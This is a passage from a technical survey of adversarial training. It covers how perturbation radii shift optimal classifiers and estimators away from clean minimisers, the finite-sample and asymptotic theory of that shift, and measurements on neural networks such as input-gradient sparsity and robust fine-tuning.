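The crossing example also suggests there can be two adversarial minimisers. The adversary favours a connection through the origin, and by symmetry this connection can join either the two label 1 regions or the two label 0 regions.

Under attack, many irregular regions can have the same risk for trivial reasons, so Frank treats two adversarial minimisers as equivalent if every region between their intersection and their union is also a minimiser. Frank calls the minimiser unique if all minimisers are equivalent. On a line, when the data have a density, every minimiser is equivalent to one made of intervals that are longer than 2ε and separated by gaps longer than 2ε. It is then enough to list the points that satisfy the balance condition and compare the few regions they can form.

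In one of Frank's examples, class 0 has density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and class 1 has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. As ε grows to 1/8, the interval that the optimal classifier labels 0 shrinks by ε at each end. At ε = 1/8 its length is 2ε, so the adversary can push every class 0 point out of it, and from then on labelling every input 1 is optimal. This change makes the optimal classifier's Hausdorff distance from the Bayes classifier jump from 1/8 to 1/4.

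Just above this radius, a classifier that keeps the small label 0 interval has the same adversarial error of 10%, and Frank's definition treats the two as equivalent. But the clean error is about 5% with the interval and 10% without it. (Frank gives a difference of about 20 points, which is more than class 0's entire share of the data.)

Genuine non-uniqueness can occur at a single radius or at all of them. Frank gives an example of the single-radius case, with densities (1 + x)/6 for class 0 and (1 − x)/3 for class 1, both between −1 and 1. As ε grows from 0 to 0.225, the optimal threshold moves smoothly from 1/3 to 0.41. At ε = 0.225, the threshold classifier ties with the one that always predicts label 1, and at larger radii only the constant classifier is optimal.

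In another example, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and label 1 has probability 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. The Bayes classifier is unique, but for every ε up to 1/3, all thresholds between −ε and ε minimise the adversarial risk. At ε = 0.2, their clean errors range from 25% at zero to 30% at either end. The theorem of Morris and colleagues does not apply here because it requires continuous densities, and these jump at zero. Where it does apply, there may still be several minimisers, but for small ε they all lie close to the Bayes classifier and hence to one another.

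*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) considers the usual convex training losses, such as the logistic loss, for data with a density. It shows that driving the adversarial version of such a loss to its minimum guarantees the lowest adversarial error if and only if the adversarial minimiser is unique in the above sense.

When two normal classes have equal variance and ε exceeds half the distance between their means, a score of zero everywhere minimises the adversarial logistic loss. A score that alternates between tiny positive and negative values, at a spacing below ε, has almost the same loss. But the adversary can then change the predicted label of every input, so the adversarial error is 100%, although 50% is achievable.

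### Whether robustness and accuracy conflict

Morris and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpart to claims that robustness reduces accuracy. They attribute the loss of accuracy to restricted model classes. That explanation fits Nakkiran's example with two-valued features, but not the example with many weak features from Tsipras and colleagues, where the conflict between robustness and accuracy depends on the radius relative to the distance between the classes.

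We can follow the boundary exactly in that model, again with 10,000 weak features (means ±0.04) and a strong feature that is 95% accurate. When the strong feature indicates label 1, the Bayes classifier disagrees with it only if the average of the weak features is below −0.0037. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius ε below 0.04 can at most bring each weak mean ε closer to zero, so the best threshold for the average, among all classifiers, is

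−log(19)/(20,000·(0.04 − ε))

The threshold is −0.0074 at ε = 0.02 and −0.0147 at ε = 0.03, where the clean accuracy is still 99.97%. The threshold tends to minus infinity as ε approaches 0.04, so in the limit the classifier uses only the strong feature.

The strong feature takes only two values, so the theorem does not formally apply to this model. But for each value, the boundary behaves as the theorem describes at small radii, moving in proportion to ε. Tsipras and colleagues attack with twice the radius at which this boundary disappears, and in their model that radius shrinks as the number of features grows. Morris and colleagues instead fix the distribution and then let ε go to zero.

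## Finite data: displacement against sampling error

Ordinary and adversarial training both work from a finite sample, so both also miss the minimiser that unlimited data would give. Write θ̂_0 and θ̂_ε for the clean and adversarial minimisers on a sample of n examples, and θ_0 and θ_ε for the minimisers on the full data distribution. Three distances are then worth separating:

- The displacement, ‖θ̂_ε − θ̂_0‖, is the change that the adversary causes on a given sample.
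- The sampling error is the distance from an estimate to its own population minimiser. It is ‖θ̂_0 − θ_0‖ for clean training and ‖θ̂_ε − θ_ε‖ for adversarial training.
- The total error, ‖θ̂_ε − θ_0‖, is the distance from the adversarial estimate to the parameter with the lowest clean risk on the full distribution.

Bartl and colleagues connect them by splitting θ̂_ε − θ_0 into (θ̂_ε − θ̂_0) + (θ̂_0 − θ_0).

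The displacement can be tiny while the other distances are large, because both minimisers come from the same data. If noise in the targets pushes the clean estimate 0.2 too high, it pushes the adversarial estimate up by almost as much, so the difference between them hardly changes. Under a strong attack, the displacement can be large while the adversarial estimate has no sampling error. In the Gaussian regression example with σ = 1, an ℓ2 adversary with ε = 1 sets every coefficient to zero on almost any large sample, so the displacement and total error are both about 1, the length of the true coefficient vector.

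### Where the shift overtakes the noise

In that example the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and a weak ℓ2 adversary shortens the coefficients by about cσε, where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The clean estimate's error along the direction of the true coefficients has a standard deviation of about σ/√n. Both quantities are proportional to σ, so the noise level cancels when we set them equal:

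n = 1/(c²ε²) = π/(2ε²)

At ε = 0.1 this is 157 examples, and at ε = 0.01 it is about 15,700. The table gives the distances along the true direction for σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, using the first-order shift and root mean square errors.

| Examples | Displacement | Clean sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.215 |
| 157 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| 2,500 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
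| 1,000,000 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.080 |

More data removes the sampling error but leaves the displacement as it was, so the total error stops falling at 0.080.

The crossover comes at a larger sample size if we measure the whole coefficient vector. Sampling error affects all d coefficients and has length about σ√(d/n), whereas the shift from an ℓ2 adversary lies along a single direction. With 100 coefficients and ε = 0.1, the two lengths are equal at about 15,700 examples. An ℓ∞ adversary moves every non-zero coefficient by cσε, so the crossover for each of them is again at 157 examples.

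Correlated inputs also change the crossover. If the true coefficients lie along a direction in which the inputs have variance v, the displacement is proportional to 1/v and the sampling error to 1/√v. The crossover is then at n = πv/(2ε²). When v is small, the clean risk is nearly flat in that direction, which increases both distances, but the displacement more. For two features with correlation 0.9 and an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.01, the crossover is at about 1,570 examples if the coefficients are equal and opposite, and about 29,800 if they are equal.

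The shift can also offset part of the sampling error. When several coefficients are estimated from noisy data, the estimated vector tends to be longer than the true one, and an ℓ2 adversary shortens it. With ten coefficients, σ = 1, a true coefficient vector of length 1 and 100 examples, an adversary with ε = 0.1 reduces the expected squared error of the estimate by roughly 8%.

### Central limit theorems for a shrinking radius

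The interesting case for large-sample theory is a radius that shrinks as fast as the sampling error, ε = τ/√n for some constant τ. Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, proved a central limit theorem for the 2-Wasserstein adversary at this rate. Let Z be a normal vector with mean zero and the covariance of the loss's parameter gradient at θ_0, and let g be the gradient of the adversary's first-order penalty there. Then, in distribution,

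√n(θ̂_0 − θ_0) → H⁻¹Z

√n(θ̂_ε − θ_0) → H⁻¹(Z − τg)

The adversarial estimate has the same spread as the clean one, but its centre moves by −τH⁻¹g. The shift disappears from the limit if ε shrinks faster than 1/√n. If ε shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates, as it does with the pointwise adversary.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the two estimates converge jointly, with the same Z in both limits. So on a single sample, θ̂_ε = θ̂_0 − εH⁻¹g up to an error of smaller order than 1/√n. To leading order, the displacement isn't random, even though both estimates are. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and convex in the parameters, and that H is positive definite. It covers ℓ2 attacks but not ℓ∞ attacks.

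A fixed shift lowers the coverage of confidence intervals. When the shift equals one standard deviation, as it does at the crossover, an ordinary 95% confidence interval centred on the adversarial estimate contains the true value only 83% of the time.

Bartl and colleagues reach the same limit by a different route. They apply their first-order formula to the sample, add the usual central limit theorem for θ̂_0, and show that the formula's coefficients converge to their population values. They also obtain the excess clean risk on new data, which is approximately

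(1/2n)(Z − τg)ᵀH⁻¹(Z − τg)

The cross term averages to zero because Z has mean zero. The expected excess is therefore the clean estimate's expected excess plus ½ε²gᵀH⁻¹g, the same amount that adversarial training adds with unlimited data. The 8% gain from shrinkage does not appear here because it is of order ε/n, which is negligible next to 1/n in the limit.

If several clean minimisers tie on the full distribution, sampling noise and the adversary both affect which one the adversarial estimate approaches. Blanchet and colleagues show that when ε = τ/√n, the estimate converges to the tied minimiser with the smallest sum of a random term and τ times the adversary's first-order penalty. When τ is small, the random term mostly determines which minimiser this is. The penalty determines it reliably only when ε is large compared with 1/√n.

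They also suggest choosing the smallest radius ε for which, with 95% probability, θ_0 is optimal for some distribution in the Wasserstein ball. For two independent standard normal features with σ = 1 and a true coefficient vector of length 1, their formula gives ε ≈ 1.73/√n. This shifts the estimate by 1.73 times the standard deviation of the clean estimate along the true direction, so a radius chosen to cover sampling uncertainty moves the estimate further than sampling error usually does.

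*Adjusted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimator in Statistical Learning* (Xie and Huo, 2023) removes the shift with a non-linear transformation of the robust estimate, which lowers the estimate's mean squared error in the limit. But adding εH⁻¹g to θ̂_ε gives θ̂_0 to leading order, so a correction of this kind gives up most of the robustness that the shift provided.

### Exact zeros under ℓ∞ attacks

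For the pointwise ℓ∞ adversary, the kink in the penalty at zero coefficients changes the shape of the limiting distribution. Xie and Huo prove for generalised linear models that, at ε = τ/√n, the truly zero coefficients have a positive probability under this distribution of being estimated as exactly zero. Under ℓ2 attacks the limit is normal, so that probability is zero.

With independent standard normal features and normal noise, the clean estimate of a zero coefficient has standard deviation σ/√n, and the kink keeps the adversarial estimate at zero whenever the clean one is within cσε of zero. The noise level cancels again, so the probability that the adversarial estimate is zero equals the probability that a standard normal variable lies within 0.80τ of zero, which is 58% for τ = 1 and 89% for τ = 2. With seven zero coefficients, the chance of estimating all of them as zero is only 2%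 for τ = 1 and 44% for τ = 2. A larger τ would set more of them to zero but also shift the non-zero coefficients further. Xie and Huo prove that for any radius proportional to a power of n, the probability of identifying exactly the right set of non-zero coefficients stays below 1.

Their remedy first fits the clean model, then trains against an adversary that may shift feature j by up to ε/|ŵ_j|, where ŵ_j is the feature's clean coefficient. The adversary can therefore shift a feature much further when its clean coefficient is close to zero. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√n but more slowly than 1/n, the method selects the right set of features with probability tending to 1 and leaves no bias in the limit.

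With σ = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = n^(−2/3) ≈ 0.002, each clean coefficient estimate has a standard error of 0.01. The second step removes coefficients whose clean estimates are below about 0.041 (four standard errors), but moves a coefficient near 1 by only 0.0017.

In a simulated regression with three non-zero coefficients out of ten and 1,000 examples, the two-step estimate was 0.025 from the true coefficients, against 0.050 for ordinary adversarial training. Part of that improvement may come from the smaller radius, since the two-step method used ε = n^(−2/3), or 0.01, while ordinary adversarial training used ε = 1/√n, or 0.032. The two-step method also needs enough data for its first step to provide useful weights. On California house prices, its prediction error was higher with 100 training examples (0.64 against 0.36) but slightly lower with 1,500 (0.32 against 0.34).

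The second step is better understood as a way to estimate coefficients than as a defence, because its adversary can make only small changes to the features the model relies on most, which are the ones a real attacker would change.

### How much data a flexible classifier needs

Sampling error is a far bigger obstacle when the classifier can be any region. Morris and colleagues extend their bounds on the distance to the Bayes boundary (√ε for Lipschitz boundaries and ε for smooth ones) to classifiers trained on n points. They assume a bounded domain in which both class densities stay above a positive constant. They represent a classifier by the set of training points it labels 1.

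The sample must resemble the full distribution at a scale finer than ε. In more than two dimensions, the distance the data must move to turn one into the other is about

η = (log n / n)^(1/d)

The theorem's √ε bound requires η to be below a constant times ε^(3/2). Its bound of order ε requires η to be below a constant times ε^(2+κ), where κ can be any fixed positive number. Under these conditions, the bounds hold with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows.

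Ignoring constants, logarithms and κ, this requires about ε^(−3d/2) examples for Lipschitz boundaries and ε^(−2d) for smooth ones. At ε = 0.1, that is about 32,000 and a million examples in three dimensions, and 10^15 and 10^20 in ten. Morris and colleagues expect ε^(−d) examples to suffice for smooth boundaries, up to a logarithm, which would still be ten billion in ten dimensions at ε = 0.1. They attribute the larger requirement to their method of proof.

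Some exponential growth is unavoidable for classifiers this flexible, because an adversary has no effect when the training points are too far apart. If all the points are at least ε from one another, a classifier that gives each point its observed label has zero adversarial risk on the sample. The clean and adversarial minimisers then coincide, and both reproduce every noisy label, however far the point lies from the Bayes boundary. For example, 10,000 uniform points in a ten-dimensional unit cube contain only about three pairs within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. The displacement on such a sample is almost zero and gives no information about the displacement with unlimited data.

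### When an attack outweighs sampling error in regression

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, ask how well any method can estimate a regression function when an attacker will shift future inputs. The training data are clean, and the error is the squared difference between the estimate at the shifted input and the true function at the original input. A parameter β describes how smooth the function is. With β = 1 its values change at a bounded rate, and with β = 2 its slope does too. In d dimensions, the lowest error that any method can guarantee over all functions of that smoothness is of order

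ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

The right-hand term is the usual sampling error. The attack's effect is larger than this error once ε exceeds n^(−1/(2β+d)) for β up to 1, or n^(−β/(2β+d)) for larger β.

Ignoring constants, with 10,000 examples in two dimensions this critical radius is 0.046 for β = 1/2, 0.1 for β = 1 and 0.046 again for β = 2. Up to β = 1, greater smoothness limits the damage an attack can do. Above β = 1, the damage stays of order ε² while the sampling error keeps falling, so weaker attacks become noticeable. For very smooth functions the critical radius approaches 1/√n, the same rate as in linear regression. In ten dimensions with β = 1, the critical radius is 0.46 because the sampling error is so large that only a strong attack adds much to it.

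An attack can exceed the critical radius without requiring a different estimator. Peng and Yang achieve the best rate by fitting polynomials to the data in small windows, whose width is the larger of ε and n^(−1/(2β+d)), the usual width without an attack. With β = 2, two dimensions and 10,000 examples, the usual width is about 0.22 and the critical radius is about 0.046. For ε between these values, the attack contributes more error than sampling does, but the usual width is still the right one. Whether adversarial training achieves this rate remains an open question.

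### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more training data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and standard models. They consider two equally likely classes whose inputs are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and independent features. The loss is −y(w·x), every weight must lie between −W and W, and the attack is ℓ∞.

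This loss has no curvature, so each weight is W, −W or zero. Let m be the sample average of y times a feature. Clean training gives the feature the weight W or −W, matching the sign of m. Adversarial training does the same if |m| exceeds ε and otherwise sets the weight to zero. For one feature with μ = W = 1 and standard deviation 2, the expected gap in clean test loss is as follows.

| Examples | Gap at ε = 0.5 | Gap at ε = 1.5 |
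|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 |

(The paper's limit for the stronger attack is twice as large, which would require a weight of −W under attack, although zero has a lower adversarial risk.)

With one example, clean training often gets the sign wrong, so using the feature has little advantage over ignoring it. As data accumulate, clean training learns the sign. At ε = 0.5, adversarial training catches up once m reliably exceeds 0.5, and the gap closes. At ε = 1.5, more data make it more certain that m is below ε, so the gap keeps growing. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the gap always grows if ε exceeds every feature's mean, and that it rises and then falls if ε is below all the non-zero means.

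Under the stronger attack, the adversarial model itself can also get worse with more data. At ε = 1.5, its average weight on the feature falls from 0.30 with one example to 0.17 with 14 and 0.006 with 100, because larger samples are less likely to exaggerate the feature enough for training to keep it. A follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), reports that more data can help such models, hurt them, or make their test error fall, rise and fall again.

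Chen and colleagues also simulated linear regression with a single weight, a true value of 1 and noise of variance 1. With standard normal inputs, the gap rose with n even at ε = 0.05, but it started far below zero. With one example, the clean estimate is y/x, and its expected squared error is infinite because x can be very close to zero. Adversarial training keeps y/x when |x| exceeds ε and otherwise sets the weight to zero. At ε = 0.05, this changes only 4% of the estimates but reduces the expected squared error to about 15. The gap then rises because more data improves both estimates, but the clean one more.

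When the inputs were 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5, the gap shrank with more data for ε up to 6 and grew for ε of 7 or more. Chen and colleagues point out that 6 is the mean input. Without noise, the adversarial population minimiser stays at the true weight up to ε = 6 and reaches zero at 6.8, the average squared input divided by the average input. Beyond 6.8, the gap grows because more data bring the clean estimate closer to the true weight and the adversarial estimate closer to zero.

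## Neural networks: what has been proved and measured

A neural network rarely has a single clean minimiser θ_0, and training rarely reaches one exactly, so ‖θ_ε − θ_0‖ has no definite value. Researchers instead compare networks from related training runs, or the functions those networks compute.

### Why the distance between weights misleads

Swapping hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, so a layer with ten of them has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent orderings. Units with the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), can also be rescaled without changing the function. In the network a·max(0, wx), the weights a = 1, w = 1 and a = 0.1, w = 10 give the same function but lie about 9 apart. Weight decay removes most of the freedom to rescale, because it favours incoming and outgoing weights of equal size, but the equivalent orderings remain.

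*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 transformers that all reached about 99% accuracy on the same number-theory task. For each of the 1,225 pairs, the study mixed the two networks' weights in varying proportions and recorded the lowest accuracy of any mixture. These lowest accuracies averaged 44%, although the original networks were functionally equivalent.

The trained weights also depend on when training stops. Under cross-entropy, as in logistic regression, they keep growing once a network separates the classes perfectly. Adversarial training may not converge at all. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) tracked the gradient during the last 2,000 steps of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The gradient was almost zero in clean training, but in adversarial training it was larger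 for larger ε. A small change in the weights can switch the adversary's best shift from one side of an input to the other, which can make the gradient of the adversarial risk jump by up to 2εM, where M is the constant from the linear bound.

Practitioners also stop adversarial training early because, if it runs too long, the adversarial error on new data rises while the training error is still falling. Li and Telgarsky (2023) credit this finding to Rice and colleagues (2020) in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*.

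### Comparisons that keep their meaning

One remedy is to give both networks the same start: copy a trained or partly trained network, continue one copy on clean data and the other under attack, and compare them. The usual check that two networks A and B are close enough for their weight distance to mean something is the loss barrier. *BUMP* (2026) defines it as

max over t from 0 to 1 of L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

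where L is the loss. This definition assumes that A and B have similar losses. A clean and an adversarially trained network do not, so a better baseline is the straight line between their two losses, which *Flat oceans* (2026) uses. In its experiments on small networks, most pairs that branched from a shared run had low loss all along the line between them, while independently trained pairs had much larger barriers. Pairs that branched later also computed more similar functions. But some pairs with low loss along the whole line still differed appreciably in their outputs, so a low barrier does not make two networks the same.

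If the networks were trained independently, we can first reorder B's hidden units to match A's as closely as possible. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes shared early training and this kind of alignment as the two settings in which the loss commonly stays low along a straight line between networks. According to the short history in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), Jordan and colleagues found that averaging aligned networks can still shrink the variance of the activations, which then need rescaling.

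We can compare two networks' predictions and input gradients without aligning their weights, because these depend only on the function each network computes. On a test set, we can measure how often the two networks predict different labels, and the average norm of each network's input gradient. Both comparisons need a baseline, since two networks trained on clean data with different random seeds also disagree on some inputs.

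### A weight bound from research on recourse

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, study advice to people whom a model refuses, for example for a loan. Such advice, called recourse, suggests a change to the application that would reverse the decision. To bound the effect of adversarial training on the advice, they first bound its effect on the weights. For a linear classifier with logistic loss and one training example x with d features, they obtain

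‖w_clean − w_adv‖₂ ≤ Nη(y‖x‖₂ + ε√d)

where N is the number of epochs and η is the learning rate. (For the label y = −1, y should be replaced by its absolute value, or the bound could be negative.)

Both runs start from the same weights. A clean step adds ηs·yx, where s is the model's probability of the wrong label. An adversarial step adds ηs′(yx − ε·sign(w)), where s′ is the same probability under attack. Since s and s′ lie between 0 and 1, the steps differ by at most η(‖x‖₂ + ε√d), and summing over N steps gives the bound. The factor √d is the ℓ2 norm of sign(w), so ε is an ℓ∞ radius here, although it is labelled an ℓ2 radius in the lemma.

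At ε = 0 the two runs are identical, but the bound is still Nη‖x‖₂. The bound also grows with training time, which minimisers do not depend on, so it compares two training runs rather than two minimisers. There may be no minimisers to compare here, because a single non-zero example is always separable, so at small radii both sets of weights grow without bound.

For x = (2, 1) and y = 1, suppose both runs start from zero and take very small steps until Nη = 10. The bound is 22.4 at ε = 0 and 23.8 at ε = 0.1. The actual distances are 0 and about 0.06.

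A bound that vanishes with ε follows from the same steps. If η is small enough, a clean gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two parameter vectors further apart. Only the difference between the clean and adversarial gradients at the same weights then accumulates, which gives

‖w_clean − w_adv‖₂ ≤ Nηε(√d + W‖x‖₂/4)

where W is the largest ℓ1 norm of the weights during the adversarial run. In the example this is 2.7 at ε = 0.1. It is still loose and still grows with training time, but it is zero at ε = 0.

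Because it relies on the original bound, the proof of Krishna and colleagues' next result, on the cost of recourse, fails when training starts from zero. The proof divides by ‖w_clean‖₂ − Δ, where Δ is the bound, and needs this difference to be positive. When training starts from zero, the clean weights have norm at most Nη‖x‖₂, so the difference is never positive.

### The wide-network version

Krishna and colleagues' second bound treats a very wide two-layer ReLU network as a fixed kernel method. Its kernel is

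K(x, x′) = x·x′(π − angle between x and x′)/(2π)

and its prediction is a weighted sum of K(x, x_i) over the training inputs. The weights in this sum are (K(X, X) + βI)⁻¹Y, where X holds the inputs and Y the labels. Krishna and colleagues call β a bias, but it acts as a ridge penalty. Adversarial training replaces X with the attacked inputs X_R, so the two weight vectors differ by at most

‖(K(X, X) + βI)⁻¹ − (K(X_R, X_R) + βI)⁻¹‖₂ · ‖Y‖₂

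This bound does go to zero as the attack shrinks to zero. However, it applies to one coefficient per training example, not to the network's weights, and the coefficients multiply different kernel functions in the two models. For example, if the attack rotated every input by the same angle around the origin, the kernel matrix would not change and the bound would be zero, but the second network's function would be a rotated copy of the first. The bound also treats X_R as fixed, whereas in adversarial training it depends on the model.

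Krishna and colleagues measured recourse, the changes suggested to people who were refused, rather than the weights. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks at eight values of the radius ε from 0 to 0.3 on three datasets: 1,000 German credit applicants, 48,842 adults with known incomes and 18,876 criminal defendants. As ε rose, the suggested changes became larger and fewer of them reversed the decision. On average, none did once ε exceeded 0.2. The size of a suggested change roughly measures the distance to the decision boundary, so these results suggest that the boundary moved away from the people refused. The differences stayed about the same in deeper and wider networks.

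### Differences in filter weights

Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, directly compared the weights of robust and standard convolutional networks, which apply many small filters to an image. They averaged the weights within each filter and plotted the distribution of these averages in the early layers of four architectures trained on CIFAR-10. The averages clustered more tightly in robust networks than in standard ones. For ResNet-18, three robust networks from different training methods had similar distributions.

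Rescaling the filters changes such a plot, although reordering them does not. These architectures normally standardise each filter's output, so multiplying a filter's weights by a constant leaves the function unchanged. A tighter cluster may therefore mean only that the weights are smaller. For the other three architectures, the robust networks also learned from several teacher networks, so the attack was not the only difference.

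Wei and colleagues explain the gap by comparing one step of clean training with one step of adversarial training from the same starting point. To first order, the results differ by ηεg, where g is the gradient of the average input-gradient norm. This difference is zero at ε = 0, whereas the bound of Krishna and colleagues is not.

Over many steps near a quadratic minimum, this one-step gap grows into the first-order shift −εH⁻¹g. Each further step multiplies the gap by I − ηH and adds another −ηεg. After k steps, the gap in a direction with curvature h has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^k of its final size. Reaching most of that size takes roughly 1/(ηh) steps, or 100,000 if η = 0.1 and h = 0.0001. Liu and colleagues note that the smallest Hessian eigenvalues of deep networks are close to zero. In the flattest directions, training therefore stops long before the shift is complete.

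In Allen-Zhu and Li's (2022) model of image data, as summarised in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025), clean training gives each hidden unit one useful feature plus a small amount, of order k/d, of each of the other features, where d is the number of features and k is much smaller than d. Adversarial examples work because of this mixture. If k = 10, d = 10,000, the features are orthogonal and the constants are 1, the mixture has length 0.1. Removing all of it would turn the unit's weights by only about 6°, compared with the 70° rotation in the linear model with many weak features.

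### Input gradients across radii

The clearest measurements of displacement in networks concern input gradients. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ radii, with five random seeds and the same weight decay throughout, and also examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. In both cases, training with a small radius left clean accuracy close to that of ordinary training but clearly lowered the ℓ1 norm of the input gradients and brought more of their entries close to zero. The results hardly varied between seeds.

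A smaller norm does not by itself mean a sparser gradient, so they also used the Hoyer measure, which ignores scale:

(√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂)/(√d − 1)

The sparsity measure is 1 if a vector has a single non-zero entry and 0 if all its entries have the same size. It rose with the radius in both sets of networks. Lunk and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships. The measure was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 after adversarial training. Training with the modified objective from their theorem gave 0.22.

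These values are still low. A long vector of independent, normally distributed numbers has a value of about 0.20. In the ImageNet networks, adversarial training at ε = 1/255 moved many gradient entries close to zero but made very few exactly zero.

Two control experiments on CIFAR-10 support the theory that the dual norm determines the effect. Stronger weight decay barely changed the Hoyer measure. Training against an ℓ2 adversary lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradients without making them sparser, and the Hoyer measure fell slightly as ε grew.

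Lunk and colleagues also tested which clean minimiser adversarial training selects when several tie. They built a two-dimensional dataset with a central square in which both labels are equally likely. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 hidden units, ordinary training produced a boundary that oscillated to fit the noise. At ε = 0.24, ℓ∞ adversarial training produced a short boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, while ℓ2 training produced roughly diagonal boundaries.

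Lunk and colleagues observe that the ImageNet networks' gradient maps approach a sparse map as the radius shrinks, whereas ordinary training produces a noisy one. This suggests a jump at ε = 0, as with tied minimisers in regression. But they tested only a few radii, and a steep continuous change below the smallest radius would produce the same observations.

### Tangent kernels and training near the start

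The tangent kernel describes how training on one input affects the prediction for another. It is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at inputs x and x′ with respect to its weights, ∇_θf(x)·∇_θf(x′). If the kernel stays fixed during training, the network behaves like a linear model with ∇_θf(x) as its features, and much of the convex theory applies.

In practice, the kernel changes during training. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) follows the kernel of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Early in training, the kernel moved further under an ℓ∞ attack than without one. After a few epochs, the adversarial kernel stopped rotating and growing, whereas the standard kernel kept growing until its norm was orders of magnitude larger. A follow-up, *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023), tracks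 the kernel after every epoch for ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training. Comparing the norms needs some care, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes the kernel but not the function. Even so, the fixed kernel in Krishna and colleagues' wide-network bound poorly matches a kernel that moves this much.

Li and Telgarsky prove that adversarial training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial risk that any function achieves. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay close to their starting values, and it assumes enough units and data, early stopping and a perfect adversary. They also show that if the logistic risk is within r of the optimum, the adversarial error with the best decision threshold is within about 1.22√r of its optimum, or about 12 percentage points for r = 0.01. The theorem does not determine the network's weights or even its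 function, because several functions can share the lowest risk, for instance if they differ only on inputs that the adversary cannot reach from the data.

### Fine-tuning a clean network into a robust one

Fine-tuning can start the clean and adversarial networks from the same point, so it is a natural way to study displacement. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adapted six clean image networks to five new tasks under ℓ∞ attack. They compared attack radii on two of the networks. Training with a radius of only 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and at 4/255 the drop was at least 10%.

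Much of this loss came from the optimisation path. When Ngnawé and colleagues started training at ε = 0 and raised ε linearly to the target, the same networks were far more accurate. The table gives some of their accuracies, in per cent, for a target of 4/255.

| Network and task | Clean, fixed ε | Attacked, fixed ε | Clean, rising ε | Attacked, rising ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, everyday objects | 80.0 | 57.2 | 85.4 | 56.4 |
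| Swin, car models | 60.2 | 29.7 | 84.7 | 43.2 |
| ViT, aircraft models | 6.4 | 2.8 | 58.6 | 13.2 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, car models | 2.8 | 1.6 | 90.9 | 74.1 |

In the last row, training at a fixed radius left the network close to guessing, although training from the same start can reach 74% accuracy under the same attack. The fixed-radius network was therefore far from the adversarial minimiser, and its distance from the clean network is weak evidence about θ_ε. Fixed-radius runs also began to learn late. At 4/255, validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 for everyday objects, around epoch 25 for cars and after epoch 30 for aircraft. The length of this delay and the final loss of accuracy had a correlation above 0.9.

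The first row shows that two networks can have nearly the same accuracy under attack but clean accuracies more than five points apart. Liu and colleagues found a similar case in 2020 when they trained a VGG network from scratch on CIFAR-10. Raising the radius gradually to 8/255 cut the clean error from 28.3% to 23.6%, while the error under attack stayed at about 56%.

*LORE* (2025) reports large losses of clean accuracy and early instability during adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, especially at larger perturbation radii. One remedy it examines penalises how far the function moves, by adding to the loss the squared distance between the new and original encoders' outputs on clean images. This simple penalty gave a poor trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

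### Paths between networks

Evidence about the loss along paths between networks is more indirect. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) starts from one robust network and fine-tunes copies of it for different attack norms, or for clean accuracy. Mixing the weights of these copies balances their strengths, so straight lines can join networks trained for different objectives if they start from the same robust network. A clean network and its adversarially fine-tuned copy would be harder to join, because the copy has to acquire its robustness during fine-tuning.

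Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, measured the adversarial loss at ε = 0.3 along the straight line from a network trained at that radius on MNIST (handwritten digits) to the network they got by continuing training at a larger radius. The loss stayed low along the whole line and fell slightly. Liu and colleagues joined independently trained networks with curves optimised for low loss. They easily found flat curves between clean networks and between networks trained at small radii, but not between networks trained at large radii. Neither study measured the loss between a clean network and a robust one, because each path joined two robust networks or two clean ones.

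### Collapse to constant predictions

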